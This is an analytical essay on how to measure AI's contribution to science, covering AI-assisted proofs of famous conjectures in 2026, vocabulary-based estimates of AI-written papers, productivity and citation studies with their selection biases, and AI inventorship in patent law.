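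Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931, but this didn't count towards the score because it cost $405. Erdős, who called the problem perhaps his first serious one, had considered sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He guessed that no such set could be much more tightly packed than the powers of two.

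The 68 attempts cost $300 each and produced two solutions, at about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then spent over $220,000 on further attempts with Astra under looser rules, which raised the total to five. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts, but solved two others in only one attempt out of three. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. But all 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures failed.

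Epoch also logs every later solution to the 68 conjectures, whether or not AI was involved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68, a quarter of the list, had been solved in under three months as of its latest count on October 29, 2026. Many of these solutions came at once in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the list existed.

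The 17 solutions may contain fewer than 17 new ideas. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one insight might conceivably solve all seven. Three of the 68 conjectures are rival answers to the same question, so a proof of one would settle the other two.

The log includes solutions found without AI, but it doesn't fairly compare the speed of people with that of AI, because AI may solve problems that people would have solved later. Suppose mathematicians working without AI would have solved three of the conjectures over the next year, but AI solves two of them first. The log will then contain one human solution instead of three, and mathematicians will look slower than they are. A fair comparison would need a second list of equally hard problems that nobody used AI on, which seems impossible to arrange now.

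### Three proofs from the autumn of 2026

It is easy to say who did the work when an AI completes a benchmark without human help, but most major discoveries are harder to attribute. For example, AI had no part in formulating the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859 and generations of mathematicians made the most famous problem in their field.

The main source on where the ideas came from is Levent Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge says that the starting point was a "toy" version of the problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there Claude took the lead. The proof links many copies of a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested making the chain about √X links long for a sum of length X over the primes. Alpöge gives this as one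 example among tens, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Most people credit the proof to Alpöge and Claude, but an AI from the rival company OpenAI may deserve some of the credit because its work seems to have contributed. Alpöge's statement includes a timeline of the advances that led to the proof, and the first entry is a result on Stepanov determinants that OpenAI announced on October 6. The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a simpler problem related to the hypothesis.

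People disagree about how much Alpöge mattered. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that AI could not have done the work alone, and cites the AI researcher Christian Szegedy's view that Alpöge made all the right choices at the right time. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. That contrast would fit a weaker version of Tao's trade-off, in which AI can solve hard problems alone but still needs an expert's guidance on the very hardest.

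I don't think Alpöge's statement can settle this.

The account describes one collaboration and doesn't show what Claude would have done without its collaborator, Alpöge. The direct test would be to give the same model the same problem and starting material without Alpöge's help. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits from a generous account of Claude's part, but a mathematician describing a career-defining proof has an equally good reason to claim more of the credit.

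The checking is much better documented. Torres lists four questions to ask of any such proof, which Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement: whether the formal statement matches the original conjecture, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean community ran checks covering all four within a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through a second, independently written checker. On November 25, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted.

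Rubinstein used Anthropic's AI coding agent to run the checks, but the proof checkers determined the result, and anyone can rerun them. Explaining the proof is going more slowly. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of AI tools from three companies, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 940-page draft of a rival proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil made the draft public a few hours after the announcement. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. How much AI sped up the result depends partly on whether Masullo can repair the draft. If he can, AI brought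 the result forward only by the time the repairs take. If he can't, the gain could be decades, since Tao had recently speculated that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050.

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which generalize matrices to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard setting, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that builds an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, that the company's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

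People therefore supplied the question and some of the checking, and the model supplied the argument. Anthropic published the paper under Claude's name, but a byline is poor evidence of how much people steered the model. If the model needed as little steering as the byline suggests, then even the weaker version of Tao's trade-off has an exception, because specialists had failed at this problem for generations. Anthropic's account of an earlier result, from August, is more useful because it lets an outsider tell who carried out each check. That result concerned the zeros of Riemann's zeta function. Claude had its subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers for earlier versions of it. It then recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined it, while another employee, Eric Easley, worked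 with Claude on a Lean version.

Also on December 2, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where a number can sometimes be factored in more than one way. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 splits into primes only as 2 × 3. If we also allow the square root of −5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. A system's class group measures how far the system is from having unique factorization, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group should occur.

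According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems. Pagano is a number theorist who also took part in the Gemini study of the Erdős problems. "Guided" could mean that he chose the target and rejected bad drafts, or that he supplied the central idea. On the autonomy scale of DeepMind's own mathematicians, the proof would stay in the top category in the first case but move down to a collaboration in the second.

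### A disputed pattern in DNA

A computer could confirm that all three proofs were correct, so only the credit was open to dispute. No such check existed for the DNA pattern that Anthropic's agents flagged in September 2026. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist, said his team already had it. Other biologists objected that the discovery lies in finding out what the pattern does.

Mestre's objection is about priority. If his team had found the pattern but hadn't published it, the agents are very unlikely to have copied it, and the case is another multiple discovery. AI's counterfactual contribution would then be small, because biologists would have learned of the pattern as soon as his team published. Dated files could show who was first. Similarly, others independently found one of Google DeepMind's Erdős solutions before DeepMind's team published it. The team could cite internal logs for the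 date of its solution, but was content to give up priority.

The objection about function would stand even if the agents had been first. The history of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, supports it. Japanese researchers reported its odd repeating sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that bacteria use them to resist viruses until 2007. Most of the work, and nearly all of the value, came after somebody noticed the repeats. Still, researchers had to notice the repeats before they could ask what they were for, so the agents' finding could still be the start of something important. Until laboratory experiments show whether it is, calling both a finished proof and an unexplained pattern "discoveries" makes AI's contribution to biology look further along than it is.

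### Successes without failures

One verified case is enough to establish that AI can do something. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like the unit distance disproof as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. A good case record can also establish who did which step, as with the August result on the zeta function. But individual cases can't establish how often AI succeeds.

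In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems and put the cost at under $2,000 each. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Including the failures, each solution would have cost $4,000 if OpenAI tried 20 problems at that price, and $200,000 if it tried 1,000.

OpenAI disclosed more about its October release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If every group counts as a success, the success rate is 9 percent. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63 percent of the groups, which lowers the rate to about 6 percent. By October 10, the company had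 withdrawn three proofs, repaired 14 others, and published the prompts for only ten. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. The difference is presumably due to the choice of problems rather than a decline in the model, so neither rate can be applied to mathematics as a whole.

Case records also tend to leave out the time people spend on AI's mistakes. Feng and colleagues say that people who claim AI is accelerating science usually list tasks AI finished faster than a person would have, but don't subtract the hours spent checking wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching the literature for earlier solutions. In the Gemini study, people had to deal with 212 candidate answers to get five new results, or about 42 answers per result. At even one hour per answer, each result would take a mathematician about a week, not counting the literature search. Feng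 and colleagues think the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems directly.

The balance has surely improved since then, because newer models solve harder problems and can often supply a Lean proof that needs far less checking. But no one has published similar accounts of the autumn's discoveries, including failed attempts and human hours. Famous conjectures are also a tiny part of science. Most researchers who use AI use it for ordinary papers, where nobody records each contribution.

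## AI use inferred from the text of papers

For most papers, the best available evidence of AI use is the text itself. AI models use certain words unusually often, and those words became much more common in scientific papers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A sudden surge in the use of "delve" across a million abstracts is hard to explain without AI, although a single use doesn't prove that an author used it. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of the literature was written with AI's help without relying on authors to disclose it. Some have also studied whether scientists who appear to use AI publish more.

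### Excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, Kobak and colleagues extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. The share of abstracts containing "delves" was 28 times the predicted share. New topics also change the vocabulary of science, but mostly by adding nouns. Nearly all the excess words during the pandemic concerned subject matter, such as the drug name "remdesivir", whereas nearly all those in 2024 concerned style, and most of these were verbs.

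Suppose that 20 out of 100 abstracts would have contained a certain marker word without AI, but 30 do. AI must have put the word into at least 10 abstracts, so authors used AI on at least 10 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because AI doesn't use the word every time, and some of the authors who used AI would have chosen the word anyway. If *q* is the observed share of abstracts with the word, *h* the share among abstracts written without AI, and *a* the share among AI-assisted ones, then:

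AI-assisted share = (*q* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*)

If 60 percent of AI-assisted abstracts contain the word, the AI-assisted share is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 25 percent. Nobody can observe this rate, *a*, directly, but it can't exceed 100 percent, so the AI-assisted share is at least (30 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 12.5 percent.

Kobak and colleagues used the simple gap, *q* − *h*, for groups of marker words, and concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used the full formula and chose groups of words so large that almost every AI-assisted text should contain at least one. This puts *a* close to 100 percent, so the minimum should be close to the true share. In simulated data, the method came within 2 percentage points of the true share.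 Applied to open-access biomedical papers from December 2025, it gave 68 percent for abstracts and 89 percent for full papers, which count as AI-assisted if AI helped with any part of the text. In passages of equal length, AI use was about twice as common in discussion sections (68 percent) as in methods sections (32 percent).

These high figures depend heavily on predicting how people would have written without AI. In one version of the calculation, about 95 percent of full papers in 2025 contained a marker word, while the earlier trend implied about 84 percent. The estimate is then 11 of the remaining 16 percentage points, or 69 percent. If scientists had picked up the fashionable words on their own, so that 90 percent of papers would have contained one without AI, the estimate would be only 5 of 10 points, or 50 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues think that such drift is small, and some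 scientists now avoid the marker words, which biases the estimate downward.

### Mixtures of human and AI text

Another method estimates *a* from examples. Researchers have an AI model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, count how often each word appears in the originals and in the rewrites, and find the mixture of the two that best matches recent papers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how Weixin Liang and colleagues did this for 1,121,912 papers published up to September 2024. AI use was highest and grew fastest in computer science, and was lower in mathematics and in Nature Portfolio journals.

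The result depends on whether the rewrites resemble what scientists really get from AI. In the example above, if the rewrites contained the marker word 40 percent of the time rather than 60, the estimate would double to 50 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 18 and 35 percent. Their collection of earlier estimates, together with their own, gives the following picture:

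| Papers | Period | Text | Method | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints | September 2024 | Abstract | Mixture | 23% |
| Nature Portfolio journals | September 2024 | Abstract | Mixture | 9% |
| Biomedical papers | 2024 | Abstract | Excess words, simple gap | at least 13.5% |
| Biomedical papers | 2024 | Abstract | Excess words, full formula | 31% |
| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | Abstract | Excess words, full formula | 68% |
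| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | Full paper | Excess words, full formula | 89% |

The table can't be used to rank the fields, because the dates and methods differ. A better source for a ranking is *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traced word use in 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines up to 2025. The vocabulary changed most in computer science, somewhat less in the health and life sciences, less again in physics, and hardly at all in mathematics. Marker words also go out of date. The use of "delve", for example, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

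These are all estimates of AI's involvement, and like the detectors used to check disclosures, they miss its help with anything but the writing. Bekkerman and colleagues also found that most other features of papers, such as their use of technical terms and the order of their sections, continued trends from before 2023.

### Adoption and output

The best-known attempt to link AI use to output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). They scored each abstract with a mixture-style detector and counted an author as an "adopter" from the first month in which one of their papers was flagged. They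 then used difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change in adopters' output with the change in similar non-adopters' output over the same period. After adoption, adopters' output was higher than that of non-adopters by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN.

The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, whose gain reached 89.3 percent on bioRxiv. This fits the idea that AI saves the most time for people writing in a second language. The data end in June 2024, so they cover chatbots but not the agents that came later.

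Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied peer-reviewed articles by 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They counted a researcher as an AI user if twelve marker words made up a larger share of the person's titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before. They paired each AI user with a similar researcher who showed no increase. The AI users published 19 percent more than their counterparts in 2023, 42 percent more in 2024 and 72 percent more in 2025. The typical researcher in the sample published 0.64 papers in 2022, and a 72 percent increase on that is less than half a paper a year.

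### Adoption dates that depend on output

The main objection to the Science paper is that its method finds a rise in output even when AI has no effect. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) points out that an author who writes more papers has more chances to be flagged. If the detector flags 20 percent of papers at random, an author has a 20 percent chance of becoming an "adopter" in a month with one paper, and a 59 percent chance in a month with four (1 − 0.8⁴). Authors therefore tend to be counted as adopters in months when they write more papers than usual.

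The month before adoption causes a bigger problem because it is the baseline for all later months. By definition, it contains no flagged papers, so it tends to have fewer papers overall. Suppose an author averages one paper a month, at random times, and never changes habits, while the detector flags 20 percent of papers regardless of AI use. A month with no flagged papers then averages only 0.8 papers. Months after adoption can include flagged papers, so they average 1. The author appears to have become 25 percent more productive (1 / 0.8), although their output never rose.

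Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose productivity didn't depend on AI. With adoption dated by the first flag, the analysis found a statistically significant gain 99.8 percent of the time. With adoption dates chosen at random, it did so 4.9 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the detector with triggers that had nothing to do with AI. These are the average gains, converted to percentages:

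| What counted as adopting AI | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| A flag from the AI detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in an abstract | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| A flag from the AI detector before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Authors who started using the word "data" seemed to gain as much as those who adopted AI. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a review of AI in scientific publishing, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that the original design doesn't identify a benefit from AI, but doesn't rule one out.

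In August 2026, Kusumegi and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the distortion is real but too small to explain their result. They argue that random flags also pick out productive authors, many of whom really did adopt AI, so these flags can pick up part of a true effect. They also note that the distortion's size depends on how often papers are flagged. When they randomly flagged 14.7 percent of papers, the same share as the detector, the detector still showed a gain about 13 percent larger than the random flags did. With a stricter detector, the difference was about 20 percent.

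Kusumegi and colleagues also tried designs that avoid the quiet baseline month. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared those people's output in early 2022 and early 2024. It rose by 17 or 25 percent, depending on the detector's threshold. A test on data from before ChatGPT found no rise. This design has no control group, so anything else that changed between 2022 and 2024 could have contributed. Another design compared new adopters with authors who had not yet been flagged, including some who were flagged later. Both groups had therefore gone through the same selection, and the gain was about 7 percent. They call this a lower bound because the comparison group includes people who soon began using AI.

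The reply makes a good case that some association remains, but a much weaker one than in the headline figures. It doesn't remove the selection effect, which arises because people who use AI differ from those who don't. For example, a scientist who has just received a large grant might both try new tools and write more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of their estimates is causal, and that they are defending the existence of a positive association, not its size.

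A related problem could affect the 72 percent figure for social scientists. Many researchers presumably used none of the twelve marker words before 2023, so a single later use would classify them as AI users. If each later paper had a 30 percent chance of containing one, a researcher with four later papers would have a 76 percent chance of being classified as an AI user, compared with 30 percent for a researcher with one. The words were also most common in 2025, so researchers who published a lot that year were especially likely to qualify. This could produce a gap that widens every year even if AI had no effect. Filimonovic and colleagues tried several other definitions and samples, which gave figures between 52 and 88 percent for 2025, but each definition relies on the text of papers published after ChatGPT's release.

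### Total output

If AI made individual scientists much more productive, the total number of papers should have risen faster. The physicist Contaldi (2026) checked this by counting arXiv submissions, without trying to detect AI text. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8 percent a year from 2022 to late 2025, the same as before ChatGPT. If half of all authors had adopted AI over those years and each wrote 36 percent more as a result, total output would have risen by 18 percent, or about 6 percent a year. All other growth would then have been only 2 percent a year, down from 8 percent before ChatGPT, so the true effect of AI was probably smaller.

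An author's paper count can also rise without more papers being written. If two people who each wrote one paper alone put both names on both papers, each person's count doubles but the total stays at two. Filimonovic and colleagues found that AI users had 17 percent more co-authors in 2025 than their counterparts, although they adjusted their main estimates for this.

Submission totals changed abruptly in early 2026, a few months after companies released models that could work independently for long periods. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science ran 17 percent above trend. Mathematics grew the most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of that growth came from more authors rather than more papers per author or smaller teams, and single-author papers nearly tripled. Theoretical fields generally grew more than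 experimental ones, as would be expected if AI had begun to do research as well as writing. Mathematics papers had shown the least sign of AI in their prose up to 2025, so a field's use of marker words was a poor predictor of where AI would raise output. Contaldi acknowledges that the case for AI's role rests on timing and differences between fields, and that submission counts do not measure quality.

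### Quality of the additional papers

The evidence on quality is mixed. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average prestige of the journals where AI users published rose by only about 1 percent. AI users' output in the top 5 percent of journals grew at least as fast as their output elsewhere, so the extra papers were not confined to weak journals. However, selective journals have limited space. If AI helps one author win a place that would have gone to another, comparing the two authors overstates the gain to science, which is only the difference between their papers.

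Kusumegi and colleagues looked at whether preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Reviewers can therefore no longer treat polished writing as a sign of careful work, though this doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

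Wang and colleagues collect more worrying cases. Submissions to the journal Organization Science rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT's release, adding to the work of editors and reviewers. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with high AI scores. Researchers judged 411 of 3,465 studies based on a large American health survey to be effectively redundant. They also showed that AI could help produce a reworded version of such a study in about two hours without setting off a plagiarism warning. A fully automated system wrote 166 machine learning papers. Of the 140 that received reviews, only 11.4 percent averaged at least six on a conference-style scale, roughly the score needed for acceptance.

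The number of papers measures progress only if the value of a paper stays the same, and AI changes that value by making papers easier to write. If the additional mathematics papers of September 2026 were worth as much as those of the year before, the field would have produced results at about twice the old rate. If each was worth a tenth as much, the rate would have risen by about 11 percent, before subtracting the time mathematicians spent reading and checking them. A count of papers can also miss progress, since it treats Anthropic's five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem as just one paper.

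## Citations, novelty scores and patents

Researchers use citations and novelty scores to estimate how much papers contribute, not just how many there are, while patents and drug trials give some idea of which results turn out to be useful. Most studies that use these measures look at AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies images of cells, rather than as a writing assistant.

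### Papers that use AI as a method

The largest such study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods rather than use them.

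They trained BERT, an early language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify every paper as AI or non-AI from its title and abstract. To check the results, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand, with three experts per paper. BERT's F1 score, which combines the share of its AI labels that were right with the share of AI papers it found, was 0.875 out of 1. One of its mistakes was a geoscience paper that used "deep" to describe uncertainty.

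BERT labelled 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total, as using AI. The most common methods in these papers include neural networks and, more recently, language models, but also principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Most of this evidence therefore concerns much older and narrower tools than the agents that proved theorems in 2026. The labels also miss AI use that authors don't mention in the title or abstract. That is why they cover so few papers, even though word counts suggest that AI helped write most of the recent biomedical papers.

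AI papers received 98.7 percent more citations a year than other papers. Scientists who had used AI published about 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who hadn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also led their first project 1.37 years sooner, if we count the last author of a paper as its leader.

### Selection among scientists

In this study, a single AI paper is enough to make someone an AI user, so scientists who write more papers are more likely to be counted as one. The study of preprints that Renault and colleagues criticized has a similar bias. If half the scientists in a field write 2 papers in a decade and the other half write 20, labelling 0.75 percent of all papers as "AI" at random would make the "AI users" look 76 percent more productive than the rest.

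To test for selection, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in their third year with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts over their first three years. By the tenth year, the AI users were getting 24 percent more citations a year. They were also publishing 10 percent more papers than scientists whose early output had been similar.

These gaps are much smaller than the fivefold and threefold ones, so most of the headline difference probably reflects which scientists use AI. Even the smaller figures may be too high. Someone who joins a well-funded computational laboratory in year three is likely both to start using AI and to publish more afterwards, and matching on the first three years can't correct for that. The comparison group also included only scientists who never published an AI paper, a condition that people who stop publishing are more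 likely to meet. Hao and colleagues conclude from the matching that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

AI papers had 19 percent fewer authors, and most of the difference was in junior scientists. AI may have replaced some of their work, but computational projects may need fewer people than laboratory ones anyway.

### Narrower topics

Hao and colleagues also argue that AI narrows science. They used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers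 that cited the same non-AI paper.

The most likely reason for the clustering is data. AI was more common on topics whose papers often mentioned data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 in the era of early machine learning to 0.43 in the era of large language models. Funding and a topic's earlier citations explained little of the clustering.

But this compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. If the AI papers are additional, science as a whole covers at least as wide a range of topics as before. It narrows only if scientists abandon other topics for ones that suit AI. Vocabulary may also explain some of the clustering, since abstracts that all mention neural networks may be placed close together whatever they are about.

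### Novelty scores

A disruption score compares the number of later papers that cite only a given paper with the number that also cite the work it built on. A paper scores high if it makes earlier work unnecessary and low if it extends that work. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had lower disruption scores, even though they received more citations.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, used other scores and came to a more favourable conclusion. They compared 697,551 AI papers published from 2004 to 2024 with 430,165 others, which they had drawn at random within each field. They dropped papers that merely discuss AI and sorted the rest into three modes:

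- **Tool:** the paper applies an existing AI model to a problem in its field.
- **Adaptation:** the paper modifies an AI model to suit such a problem.
- **Foundational:** the paper develops new AI methods.

Ding and colleagues measure novelty in two ways. A paper has high recombinant novelty if it ranks in the top 10 percent of its field for citing combinations of journals that other papers rarely cite together. It has object novelty if its title or abstract contains a phrase new to science that at least one later paper reuses. A paper has impact if it is in the top 10 percent for citations in its field and year.

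A paper's creativity score is the average of its percentile ranks for novelty and citations. A paper counts as highly creative if its score is in the top 10 percent of the sample, so it needn't excel at both. If novelty and citations were unrelated, a paper at the 99th percentile for citations would qualify with novelty at only the 57th.

The table gives the difference from non-AI papers in percentage points, after adjustments for things like year, field and the number of authors.

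| Outcome | All AI papers | Tool | Adaptation | Foundational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recombinant novelty | +16.1 | +19.1 | +12.0 | +10.3 |
| New phrase that others reuse | +5.0 | +2.3 | +10.2 | +7.3 |
| High impact after 3 years | +8.9 | +7.5 | +12.0 | +8.4 |
| High impact after 10 years | +9.6 | +8.7 | +11.6 | +8.6 |
| High creativity (recombinant novelty, 3 years) | +11.6 | +12.6 | +10.3 | +8.4 |

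When novelty was measured by new phrases, the creativity gap after three years was 5.6 points for all AI papers, 10.1 for adaptation papers and 3.3 for tool papers.

The largest number in the table is the least convincing, because a paper that applies computer vision to cell biology has to cite both computer science and biology, so it scores high on recombinant novelty even if the idea is routine. Ding and colleagues admit that this may explain much of the effect for tools. New phrases are harder to produce by accident, but the result for new phrases depends on the adjustments. Before adjustment, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase (20.6 percent against 22.4 percent).

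The evidence is stronger for adapting AI models than for using them as tools. Adaptation scores higher on new phrases and citations. Tool use scores higher on recombinant creativity, but that lead disappeared when Ding and colleagues excluded computer science. Scientists who can rebuild an AI model for their own field may be unusually able or work in unusually good teams, which could explain some of adaptation's advantage.

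AI papers can get higher novelty scores and still cover a narrower range of work as a group. A thousand papers that each apply image recognition to a different set of biopsies would all draw on an unusual combination of literatures but be much alike.

### What citations measure

A citation shows that a later author noticed a paper, and more authors are likely to notice a paper when more are writing about its subject. AI research has grown very fast, so a medical paper that uses a neural network can collect citations from a growing number of AI papers, while the studies compare it with medical papers on subjects that may not be growing at all. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns that scholars may choose topics for the chance to use AI, because they expect it to make their work more visible.

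Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with papers from an earlier fashion, those with "nano" in the title. The nano papers also had a citation advantage at first, but it eventually disappeared, while the advantage of AI papers has lasted. This is some evidence that AI papers are useful and not just fashionable. However, the AI boom isn't over, so an old paper on neural networks still has a growing audience.

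*Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) measured the share of each paper's references that were AI research. Papers with a higher share tended to receive more citations over the next five years in many fields, but fewer in engineering, economics and materials science.

Citations also take years to accumulate. The three-year count for a paper published today won't be complete until the end of 2029. Ding and colleagues therefore left papers from 2022 onwards out of their three-year analysis, so it covers no research done with ChatGPT or later agents.

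### Inventors on patents

In most countries, every patent names its inventors, but patent offices generally accept only people as inventors, just as journals generally accept only people as authors. Stephen Thaler, who developed an AI system called DABUS, set out to change this. In 2018 he applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and he later named DABUS as the inventor of both. According to The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the applications, they were eventually filed in 18 jurisdictions.

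South Africa granted a patent in 2021 that names DABUS, Stephen Thaler's AI system, as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves a patent. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022 that an inventor must be a natural person, and the UK Supreme Court ruled the same in 2023. Germany's highest civil court also requires a human inventor, but held in 2024 that this person need only have caused the invention to be made. India's patent office rejected Thaler's application too and found the invention, a food container, obvious, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk reported in July 2026 in *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision*.

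The United States Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) replaced guidance from the year before. Under it, inventorship depends on "conception", which means the inventor must have had a specific and settled idea of the complete invention, not just a goal or a research plan. AI systems may supply ideas, but the office treats them as instruments, like laboratory equipment. Examiners must reject any application that lists an AI as an inventor. Otherwise they presume that the people named are the true inventors. The office will handle questions of inventorship "basically by ignoring them", according to the law firm Renner Otto in *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*.

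The European Patent Office doesn't check who invented something either, and disclosing an AI's role can lead it to refuse an application. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* describes how Thaler filed another application that named himself as the inventor but included an addendum saying that DABUS had conceived the idea. The office refused it because the two statements contradicted each other. Thaler then offered to drop the addendum. The appeal board said this would apparently have solved the problem, but the offer came too late.

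American courts may be stricter than the patent office. The USPTO's guidance doesn't bind them, and judges had not ruled on its approach by mid-November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). *Thaler v. Vidal* left open whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help, as Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* (2026) notes. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* advises companies accused of infringing a patent to consider arguing that no human made the invention. 商傳媒 adds that, on one reading of a recent case, a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent.

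Lawyers therefore tell patent owners to keep detailed records of what people contributed, including their prompts. These records could be excellent evidence if lawsuits make them public, although owners have an incentive to exaggerate the human contribution. For now, the inventor field doesn't show whether AI contributed, so a patent on a molecule that an AI agent designed overnight looks the same as a patent on one that a chemist spent ten years finding.

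### Counting patents by content

Analysts can instead count the patents that describe AI. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports that 107,279 were granted worldwide in 2025, up 83 percent in three years. Patents on generative AI have grown faster. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) cites a World Intellectual Property Organization count of patent families, each of which groups the filings for one invention. Published families rose from about 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025.

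Counts of AI patents measure inventions about AI, whether or not AI helped make them. An engineer who patents a better chatbot designed without AI's help adds one to the count. A drug company that patents an AI-designed molecule may add nothing, because the patent covers the molecule and doesn't have to describe how anyone found it.

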